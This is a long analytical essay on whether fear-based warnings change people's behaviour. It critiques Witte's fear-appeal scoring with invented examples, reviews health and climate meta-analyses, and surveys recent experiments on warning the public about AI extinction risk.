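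Joyce, the bookkeeper in Ohio, could fill in this questionnaire about the licence-plate cameras, with objecting at the council meeting alongside the six people she knows would come as the remedy. Two more invented people could fill it in about the danger that AI will kill everyone, with writing to Congress as the remedy. Kyle, Joyce's nephew, expects AI to kill everyone and sees no way to prevent it. Ray, who owns the plumbing firm, thinks AI is hype. Each belief has two statements, rated from 1 to 7, and each total adds up two beliefs, so both totals can run from 4 to 28.

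| | Joyce (cameras) | Kyle (AI) | Ray (AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Susceptibility | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 1, 1 |
| Severity | 5, 4 | 7, 7 | 2, 1 |
| **Threat total** | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| Response efficacy | 6, 5 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Self-efficacy | 7, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| **Efficacy total** | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| **Score** | +2 | −13 | +15 |

Joyce's small positive score is reasonable. She is worried, thinks the council might listen, and would go to the meeting if her tax return were not due. Kyle's score also fits the theory. His self-efficacy is high because he knows how to write a letter, but he thinks it would achieve nothing.

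Ray will never write to Congress about the danger, because he doesn't think there is one. Yet he has the highest score of the three, which by the formula means he should be controlling the danger. He agrees that a letter is easy to write and that Congress could probably restrain AI companies if it wanted to, and subtracting his threat total of 5 leaves his score far above zero. If he became slightly more worried, his score would fall, although he would be more likely to act.

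Witte's theory covers people like Ray, who perceive no threat and so do not respond, but the formula leaves that step out. The National Cancer Institute notes that Witte requires perceived threat to reach a certain level before people consider acting, but never gives that level a number. A teaching slide from the University of Pittsburgh has students add up the two totals, subtract and look at the sign, with no instruction for people who see no threat.

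A researcher therefore has to check threat before calculating the score, and the threat total alone may not be enough. Ray might think that an AI that killed everyone would be as bad as anything could be, and give severity two 7s. His threat total would then be 16, exactly in the middle of the range, and he would still score +4. Only his two 1s for susceptibility would show that he doesn't expect it to happen. Rogers's original multiplication would have avoided this problem.

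Kyle's result raises a different problem, because with a threat total of 27 he could get a positive score only by giving the remedy a perfect 28. Nearly everyone who takes extinction seriously would therefore be classified as controlling fear, including people who campaign to prevent it.

Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014) found something similar when they surveyed 121 smokers in New South Wales for *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*. Most of the smokers thought smoking very dangerous. Eighty-four percent had negative scores on the scale, which should have meant denial and little interest in quitting, but 62 percent of those people had a high intention to quit.

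Witte's own studies partly avoided this by first converting each total into a standard score, which measures how far a person is above or below the group's average. But the average score is then always zero, so roughly half of any group will usually have positive scores, however frightened or indifferent the group is. In Witte's two studies of students who had read a message about AIDS, the splits were 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. In both studies, students with positive scores had better attitudes to condoms but not significantly stronger intentions to use them. In the second study, they also did not report using condoms significantly more six weeks later. Witte described the statistical support as weak and the studies as pilots.

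The researcher Lucy Popova has criticised the score because it shows only the difference between threat and efficacy, so it can't separate people who are high on both from people who are low on both. Following her suggestion, Gould and colleagues sorted their smokers into four groups:

- High threat, high efficacy (54 people): they were more likely to intend to quit, as Witte's model predicts.
- High threat, low efficacy (39): they showed no more denial or avoidance than the rest, and many had banned smoking at home.
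- Low threat, high efficacy (9): eight of them had a high intention to quit, perhaps for reasons other than health.
- Low threat, low efficacy (19): 15 of them showed a lot of denial or avoidance, although the model predicts indifference.

The groups are small, and "low" threat was low only by the standards of people who had seen years of graphic health warnings. Still, four groups are more informative than one score, because they would separate Joyce, Kyle and Ray. The second group is also a reason to be cautious about Kyle. By Witte's model he should be avoiding the subject, but he may equally well read about it every night.

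### Why these models fit AI badly

Rogers and Witte developed their models mainly for dangers that people can reduce for themselves, such as smoking. Haag and colleagues write that a key assumption of protection motivation theory is that an individual can respond effectively to the danger. Most remedies for loss of control over AI are not something an individual can carry out effectively alone.

People who have little faith in a health remedy are often mistaken, and a campaign can correct them with a leaflet. But Kyle's score of 1 for response efficacy may be quite accurate, since one letter among a million changes very little. A campaigner who told him otherwise would mislead him. She could honestly tell him what large numbers of letters have achieved in the past, but that is information about collective efficacy, which neither model includes.

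The wording of the questions can change the result. Joyce rated the effect of going to the meeting with six other people. If the questionnaire had asked about going alone, she might have answered 2 and 2 on response efficacy. Her efficacy total would then have been 17 and her score −5, which would put her in fear control even though the cameras were the same.

A questionnaire on AI would need to ask respondents whether enough people acting together could bring about the change, whether they expect others to take part, and whether they think their own part would matter. Kyle might believe that a million letters would move Congress and still not write, either because he expects nobody else to write or because he expects enough letters to be sent without his.

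Haag and colleagues mention one existing measure that comes close. In a study of home computer users, Anderson and Agarwal asked whether people thought securing their own computer could help secure the internet. The question covers people's belief in their own contribution to a shared result, but not whether they expect everyone else to do the same.

Warnings should perhaps focus more on whether a remedy works than on how easy it is. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found that frightening messages worked better when they included evidence that the recommended action was effective, but not when they assured people that they could do it. If the same is true of AI, telling Kyle that writing to Congress takes five minutes will not help much.

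It is also hard to tell whether a collective remedy is working. Haag and colleagues describe this problem in computer security, where users may not notice a successful break-in and can't see whether their precautions made any difference. Similarly, if someone writes to a senator about AI and nothing terrible happens, she won't know whether the letters helped or the danger was never real, and she has little to keep her confidence up for the next campaign.

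Another gap is that susceptibility usually means the risk to oneself, but people may want to act on AI to protect their children or strangers. Rogers extended his theory to threats against other people and even other species. He and Mary Lou Shelton also found that when others are in danger, a message can be more effective if it arouses empathy as well as fear. Questions about AI should therefore cover harm to others, which respondents in the AIMS survey rated as more likely than harm to themselves.

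Protest is a problem for Witte's model too. Her examples of fear control include people who live beside a nuclear reactor and hold angry protests. She also quotes a local activist who got involved for her children's sake and said, "I stayed in it because I got so angry." Witte treats this as lashing out, which may be fair if the anger is only a release. But when only governments or companies can reduce a danger, protest may be the most direct danger control open to an ordinary person. It seems better to classify a protest by whether the protesters are trying to change what happens, and to consider their anger separately.

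Ray presents the opposite difficulty. Witte measured denial by asking people whether the message was "exaggerated" or "overblown". Ray would agree with both words, but so would a computer scientist who had studied the arguments for months and found them weak. Some people who call AI hype may be protecting themselves from a frightening thought, but this answer alone can't show which people are doing so. Witte knew that people may not realise they are avoiding a subject, so she also asked participants to list their thoughts and tested their memory of the message. A study of AI would need similar measures, and would need to ask whether people trust whoever gave the warning, before it could count Ray's disbelief as a response to fear.

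## What decades of tests say about frightening people

Witte's model predicts that a frightening message will persuade people who trust the remedy and put off people who don't. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on frightening messages, most of them about health. Typically one group gets an alarming message, for example about lung disease, and another gets a milder message or none. The researchers then compare what the groups think, intend or do. Many experiments had fewer than 100 participants, so chance could easily distort any single result. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining many experiments and giving more weight to the larger ones.

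### The average effect

Most meta-analyses express their results as an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores within the groups. Suppose smokers who saw a warning rate their intention to quit at 4.6 out of 7 on average, smokers who didn't see it average 4.0, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. Then d is 0.6 divided by 2, or 0.3.

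*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest meta-analysis. The researchers considered 430 reports and kept 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each sample they compared the group that saw the most frightening message with the group that saw the least frightening one, or none. They averaged all the measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one effect size (d) for each sample. The average d across samples was 0.29, and the true average probably lies between 0.22 and 0.35.

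A d of 0.29 means that a randomly chosen person who was warned would score higher than a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 58 percent of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If warnings made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent. The table converts some of the other results from the same meta-analysis in the same way.

| Result in Tannenbaum and colleagues | d | How often the warned person scores higher |
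| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect, for comparison | 0 | 50% |
| Actions that people must repeat | 0.21 | 56% |
| All attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 | 58% |
| One-off actions | 0.43 | 62% |
| How afraid people said they were | 1.00 | 76% |

In PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect small but also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". An average d of 0.29 doesn't support a doubling. By the conversion she and her colleagues used in the meta-analysis, if 20 in 100 unwarned people would get a vaccination, about 30 in 100 warned people would.

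The messages clearly frightened people. In the 71 samples where researchers asked about fear, the effect on fear was d = 1.00, more than three times the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The gap was even bigger for road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments and found that threatening messages made people much more afraid (a correlation of 0.64). But in the 27 samples on driving safety that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11, small enough to be chance.

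The effects also varied widely between experiments, so the average of 0.29 is a poor guide to what any particular warning will do. In one anti-smoking study in the meta-analysis, by Wong and Cappella, a high-threat message raised smokers' intentions to quit by 0.81 when it included advice on quitting, but had almost no effect (−0.01) when it offered little such help.

The people in these experiments were 23 years old on average, two thirds of them were women, and 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students. The effect was 0.34 among students and 0.14 in the 45 samples from the general population. This difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to expect an effect smaller than 0.29 on a middle-aged person who reads a warning in the news.

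### The dispute over whether fear backfires

The Dutch health psychologists Peters, Ruiter and Kok think most of this evidence is too weak to count. In *Threatening communication* (2013), they accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the remedy, in every combination, and then measured behaviour. Only six experiments qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71).

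Five years later, Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues went further in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018). They argued that sound research does not support fear appeals at all, and that people who doubt they can cope react defensively. The article was partly about the pictures, such as those of diseased lungs, that many countries require on cigarette packets.

In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) replied with a trial in which they and their colleagues had randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to carry either pictorial warnings or the existing text warnings on their packets for four weeks. Smokers with the pictures were more likely to forgo cigarettes, to try to quit and to stop for at least a week, although the packets had no message telling them they could quit.

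Brewer and colleagues also set the two sides' meta-analyses side by side. These are the effects of frightening messages on behaviour alone:

| Meta-analysis | Experiments | d with high efficacy or an efficacy message | d without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 70 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 | 0.31 | −0.31 |

Both figures in the last column are small enough, given the number of experiments, to be due to chance. Six experiments are too few to show whether frightening messages without an efficacy message backfire. Brewer and colleagues conclude that they do not, which is too confident because −0.31 is as large as the benefit in the same row. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for harm in many kinds of message, action and audience, and found no category in which the average effect was reliably negative.

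Part of the disagreement is about which outcomes matter. Of the experiments Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, 161 measured intentions and only 70 measured behaviour. Frightening messages that didn't mention a remedy still strengthened people's intentions to act (0.27), but had no clear effect on their behaviour. Behaviour is the better measure for a campaigner who needs people to turn up, though there is much less evidence about it.

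The two sides also define a message without efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message assured people that the remedy worked or that they could manage it. If a leaflet on flossing omits this assurance, most readers will still believe that they can floss, but someone who has just read that a remedy is unreliable has a reason to doubt it.

Bigsby and Albarracín separated these cases in their meta-analysis of 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. It covered only intentions and behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.31. Albarracín also worked on the earlier meta-analysis that found 0.29, and the two share many experiments, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. Frightening messages that cast doubt on the remedy, such as "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV", still had a positive average effect of 0.23 in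 17 comparisons. When messages told people that the action would be hard for them, the effect was 0.09, and the true effect may be zero. Both results fit poorly with Witte's model, but there were few such experiments, partly because many researchers consider it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves.

Frightening messages have backfired in some experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of children sick with vaccine-preventable diseases. The images increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. In Witte and Morrison's experiment on safer sex among teenagers, the group that received the more frightening message did worse than the other group by 0.32. A few negative results will occur by chance among hundreds of experiments, but these two are a reason to test a frightening message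 before sending it to millions of people.

An average can also miss harm to a minority, because it will still be positive if a message persuades most of its audience but drives a few people into denial. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer studies that compare different levels of fear within the same person. These find a curved relationship between fear and persuasion, as Janis and Feshbach suspected in 1953, whereas comparisons between groups seem to show persuasion rising steadily with fear. Few researchers have used the within-person design, so it is too early to say where the curve bends.

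Experiments that compare groups give no reason to make a message as frightening as possible. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest and middle levels of fear in 21 samples that had at least three levels. The difference was −0.05, which is close to zero, although with so few samples the true value could be moderately positive or negative.

### Teaching people what to do

The sides agree more than their articles' titles suggest. Albarracín told PsyPost that training people in the skills they need will probably work better than fear in most contexts. Brewer and colleagues, who defend the pictures on cigarette packets, think the pictures would work even better with a message that builds smokers' confidence.

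Telling people that a remedy works also had a larger effect than frightening them. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons in which everyone saw a frightening message but only some people also read that the remedy worked, with or without an assurance that they could manage it. Adding this information had an effect size of 0.79 on intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.31 for adding fear. At 0.79, someone who received the information would score higher than someone who didn't about 71 percent of the time. Peters and colleagues found a similar pattern in their analysis of six experiments, with effect sizes of 0.71 for efficacy and 0.31 for threat.

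This comparison slightly overstates the effect of efficacy information, because some people in the other group had read that the remedy was poor. It also applies only to people who were already frightened. Peters and colleagues found that efficacy had no effect when threat was low, so a leaflet of practical advice may have little effect on people who don't think they are in danger.

The evidence is less clear on what to teach. Bigsby and Albarracín found no added benefit from assuring people that they could carry out the remedy. But they also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which grouped experiments by whether they had actually changed people's beliefs. The effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.98 when people came to believe both that the remedy worked and that they could carry it out, compared with 0.38 when only the first belief grew stronger.

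These findings are compatible if telling people that something is easy often fails to convince them. A smoker who has failed to quit four times won't believe a poster that says "You can do it", but she might believe she can quit after a counsellor has helped her through the first week. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one article that varied the two kinds of information independently, so their result for self-efficacy comes mostly from comparing messages that also differed in other ways.

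### One-off and repeated actions

Frightening messages worked about twice as well for one-off actions as for repeated ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 in 82 samples where people had to do something once, such as sign up for a course on managing stress. The effect was 0.21 in 166 samples where they had to keep doing something, such as strapping a child into a car seat on every journey. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

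Robertson predicted this in 1975, arguing that people comply more readily with a single request because it takes less effort. It may also matter that fear fades, since people have to keep up a repeated action after the fear has gone. Many repeated actions also involve habits that people enjoy or are addicted to, such as smoking. The meta-analysis can't separate these explanations. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest testing them by presenting the same action as either a single step or a lasting commitment.

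Picture warnings on cigarette packets are one way around the problem. In a four-week trial by Brewer and colleagues, a pack-a-day smoker saw the warning about 600 times, usually with a cigarette within reach. The pictures made smokers think more about the harm and about quitting, but did not change how risky they thought smoking was. The pictures seem to have worked through fear, disgust and sadness. The effect may start to weaken after some months or years, so many countries change the pictures from time to time.

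Frightening news about licence-plate cameras might therefore get Joyce to the first council meeting, but it probably won't get her back in the spring, when the contract comes up again. A camera she passes every morning might serve as a reminder, as the warning on a cigarette packet does for a smoker.

### Messages of doom about climate change

Climate change resembles loss of control over AI more than smoking does, because a household acting alone can do almost nothing about either. The evidence on frightening people about it is less encouraging. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 in 11 comparisons on the environment and society, the smallest for any topic. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 in 13 samples, but they included attitudes, which are easier to change than intentions or behaviour.

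In the largest experiment, a team led by Madalina Vlasceanu tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). One message presented scientific findings about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of many news articles. The researchers asked participants whether they would share a climate post on social media. They also gave them the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight per participant.

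The doom message increased willingness to share the post by 12.1 percent, more than any of the other ten interventions. But people who read it completed fewer pages than the control group, and so planted fewer trees. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Some of those that reduced it were not frightening, so fear is probably not the whole explanation. Reading a long message may have left people with less patience for a dull task.

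Someone who finds searching for numbers a pointless way to help the climate might still go to a march. But the task takes effort, while sharing a post takes almost none. A group that judged its warnings by how widely people shared them would have picked the doom message as the best of the eleven and missed that it led to fewer trees.

Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole had reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009). They asked small groups in Britain about pictures and symbols of climate change. Pictures of disaster caught attention and made the subject seem important, but also tended to make people feel they could do nothing about it. Pictures of ordinary measures, such as saving energy at home, made them feel more capable. They concluded that fear attracts attention but is generally a poor way to get people personally involved.

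O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole recorded what people said about pictures, not what they did afterwards. They also learned more about which pictures made people feel able to act than about which actions would work. A picture of a low-energy light bulb may raise self-efficacy because anyone can change a bulb, but changing it does little about climate change.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tried to make the danger of climate change more personal. They gave American parents of children aged 15 or younger one of three texts about life in 2050. One group read a factual report, another read an AI-written letter in the voice of a stranger living then, and a third read one in the voice of their own child. For this last group, the AI used the child's name, age, gender and home town. Every text described a bad future with little climate action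 and a better one with a lot.

Afterwards the parents rated a package of climate policies from 1 to 7. They also received a 50-cent bonus, which they could keep or donate to a tree-planting charity. The main analysis covers the 1,654 parents who read about both futures.

Reading a letter raised parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by about half a point, but average support for the policies was almost the same in all three groups. Parents who read a letter were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to donate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A letter from their own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

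Parents who read a letter also rated the good future as less likely than those who read the report, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. People who thought the good future more likely tended to support the policies more. The letters may therefore have raised support for the policies through empathy but lowered it by making success seem less realistic. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so this possible explanation needs its own test.

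The trial is also a weak test of fear, because the letters did not make parents more afraid than the report did. Parents who were more afraid of climate change supported the policies more, but that doesn't show that frightening other parents would increase their support. The main analysis also left out everyone who had not read about both futures, leaving 659 parents in the report group and only 480 in the group with letters from their own child. If the less interested parents gave up on the letters more often, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

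In the 63-country tournament, having people write a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, but only by 2.6 percent. The American parents read a letter instead of writing one, which may partly explain why it had no visible effect.

### How far the results apply to AI

The health experiments help predict some effects of warnings about AI. Such warnings will probably frighten people more easily than they change what people do, and people will probably sign a petition more readily than they keep going to meetings. A campaign that tells people what to do, and gives good evidence that it works, should do better than one that only describes the danger. These patterns are common across topics, so it would be surprising if AI were an exception.

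The size of the effects is much less certain. Four fifths of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, where campaigners can often say truthfully that the remedy works. Nobody can truthfully say that a letter to Congress will work, so efficacy information may have an effect smaller than 0.79 in warnings about AI.

Most of these tests also measured effects over a much shorter time than it takes to negotiate rules for AI companies. Researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in 194 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, and they waited more than two weeks in only 27.

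Warnings about extinction also tend to stress how terrible the outcome would be, as the 2023 statement did. In the meta-analysis, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Those that stressed only people's own susceptibility did change behaviour, though the estimate is imprecise. For AI, this suggests explaining how the danger would reach the reader instead of describing its severity in stronger terms.

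The source of a warning may also matter. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected frightening messages from respected public institutions to work better than messages from companies with something to gain, but too few experiments described the source to test this. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who sell it, whereas most health warnings come from doctors or public agencies.

Computer security is probably the nearest field to AI where researchers have tried fear appeals. Renaud and Dupuis (2020) reviewed that work and found that its designs and results varied too much for them to derive recommendations easily. Instead, they proposed a standard procedure for future experiments.

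The health results can still illustrate how much the wording of a warning might matter. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people would write to their representative about AI without any warning. If a frightening message affected them as much as it affects health behaviour, about 13 in 1,000 would write after a message that left out the remedy, and about 22 after one that included it. The increase from 10 to 13 is so small that it may not be real. After either message, more than 970 in 1,000 would not write.

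## What happens when researchers warn people about AI

Researchers have tested far fewer warnings about AI than about smoking or unsafe sex. Most of the tests described here date from 2023 or later and measure opinions within minutes of the warning. People usually rate the danger somewhat higher afterwards. Very few researchers have counted acts such as signing a petition, so the effect on what people do is much less clear.

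### Surveys before and after a warning

The simplest way to measure a warning's effect is to ask people the same questions before and after they see it. A group that campaigns on threats to human survival did this in 2023, in ten surveys of 50 people each from the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw a news article or video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos raised it more than articles.

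The group also asked people twice to rank events that could cause extinction, and counted them as more aware of AI if they ranked it higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time. Between 26 and 64 percent qualified, depending on the article or video. But the group counted anyone who ranked AI lower as unaffected. People rarely answer a question exactly the same way twice, so some would have counted as more aware even if the warning had no effect. The average estimate is a better measure because decreases cancel out increases.

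Participants can also guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who answers a question about extinction, watches a video about AI and extinction, and then sees the same question again may give a higher number just to be polite.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even less reliable, because they have to remember what they thought before. Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation.

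Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, interviewed him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

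The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one, and 54 did not change their answer.

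The talk had the largest effect on newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, but two people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

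A third of the Harvard audience gave a higher estimate after an hour, while four fifths of Wilson's participants said they were more concerned after three minutes. The Harvard estimates were in ranges, so small changes didn't show up, and the two audiences were different. But some of the gap probably comes from asking Wilson's participants to judge whether they had changed their own minds.

The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. We can therefore learn little from the survey about people like Ray, the owner of the plumbing firm, who thinks AI is hype and would not have gone.

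### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three experiments in 2024 on 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each experiment had a control group that saw no warning, which made it easier to tell what the warnings did.

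Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and could be due to chance.

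Respondents rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone could therefore give a higher rating because she now thought AI could kill everyone, without expecting it to happen. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from thinking about AI for a few minutes.

For present harms, these are the changes among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group:

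| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Reliable after correction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

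The correction accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if all were false, three or four would probably pass the usual test of significance by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the complaint, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Based on that experiment's figures, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about present harms.

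Warnings about extinction could still distract public institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a parliamentary committee uses its afternoon to discuss extinction, it has less time for biased hiring software, even if every member worries about both.

In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The title of the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, therefore fits the likelihood ratings but not the impact ratings. Oddly, people rated the impact of the end of humanity no higher than that of misinformation, perhaps because they find it hard to imagine the consequences of something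 they don't expect to happen.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people much more to read in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks", affects readers' opinions of it. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave some people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One passage said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

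The analysis covers 97 readers of the Doomsday packet and 718 readers of neutral articles. Before and after reading, people answered questions about AI, including whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced systems. Hou and colleagues call the packet's effect on readers' views substantial, while describing AI in human terms in the neutral articles made little or no difference. A text's claims about the danger seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

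The Doomsday readers earned $16.50 each and took a short test after every article, and 97 out of 100 passed. Most people who come across a warning like Coxon's have no such reason to read to the end. The experiment shows what can happen when people take in a warning, but not how many would do so on their own.

### What fear adds to hope

An Oxford master's student compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI in an experiment on 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group was the control.

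All three articles were warnings, but the fearful one left out the remedy, so the comparison partly tests the effect of omitting it.

| Outcome | Fearful article | Hopeful article | What fear adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived risk of extinction | Largest increase | Smallest increase | A higher rating |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Higher than control | Higher than control, with the highest average | Nothing detectable |
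| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Largest increase | Smaller effect | More support |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Small increase | Small increase | Nothing clear |

The fearful article raised the share of people who rated the risk of extinction 7 out of 7 from 2 percent in the control group to 9 percent. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 21 more people in a group of 300. The article also cut the share who gave the lowest rating to a third of the control group's.

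An article meant to evoke fear won no more support for a regulator than one meant to evoke hope. Readers found the fearful article less credible, and the hopeful one left them more convinced that regulation would work. People who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more, so the fearful article may have gained support by frightening people and lost some of it by being less believable.

People who felt hopeful were less keen on a pause, which makes sense because someone who has read that experts are making progress on the risks has less reason to want development to stop. Telling people about a remedy may increase their support for it and reduce their support for a more drastic one. A campaigner who wants a pause might therefore do better to describe how it would work than to describe progress in general.

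The student randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings people had while reading them, so explanations based on those feelings are less certain than the differences between groups. With about 300 people per article, only differences of roughly 0.16 standard deviations or more would count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a small advantage for either article on regulation. The study also used only one article of each kind, and the fearful one may have been less credible for reasons unrelated to fear. The student has said that the study tested too many things without firm predictions.

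### Extinction, jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings about extinction with warnings about other dangers of AI. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times.

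Of the six themes, messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Existential risk scored lowest overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices have an advantage over ratings, because nobody can call every message very important. But one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could strongly affect its score. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real". Without it, the theme would have had an average score. A better message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

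People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A frightening message about jobs might therefore lead people to take a course rather than join a protest.

Two controlled experiments suggest that even warnings about jobs, the winning theme, may not achieve much. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a made-up statement in which a politician said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none.

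In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic beforehand, presumably because the others were already worried.

The researchers then asked whether people would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 points and the balanced statement by 3.5, but the pessimistic statement made no significant difference. The study's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore describes the effect of the optimistic and balanced statements but not of the warning.

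This is consistent with the Oxford experiment, because the two studies used different kinds of hope. The hopeful article said the danger was real and people were working on it, while the optimistic politician said AI would create jobs. The balanced statement is closer to the hopeful article, but it presented the outcome as uncertain, and some readers may have concluded that they could wait and see.

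Almost 43 percent of participants promised to sign the petition, and at the end of the survey they got a link to the real one. Only about 3 percent of all participants signed, or roughly one in 14 of those who had promised. Some probably didn't sign because they just wanted to finish the survey, as the link came on the last screen and led to another website. Still, signing an online petition takes a minute, and most campaigns ask for more.

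Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so even this study does not show whether a warning makes people more likely to sign. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the four groups no longer differed in their views on intervention. The American election and the fall of the German government had happened between the two surveys, and either could have overridden the effect of reading a few paragraphs about AI.

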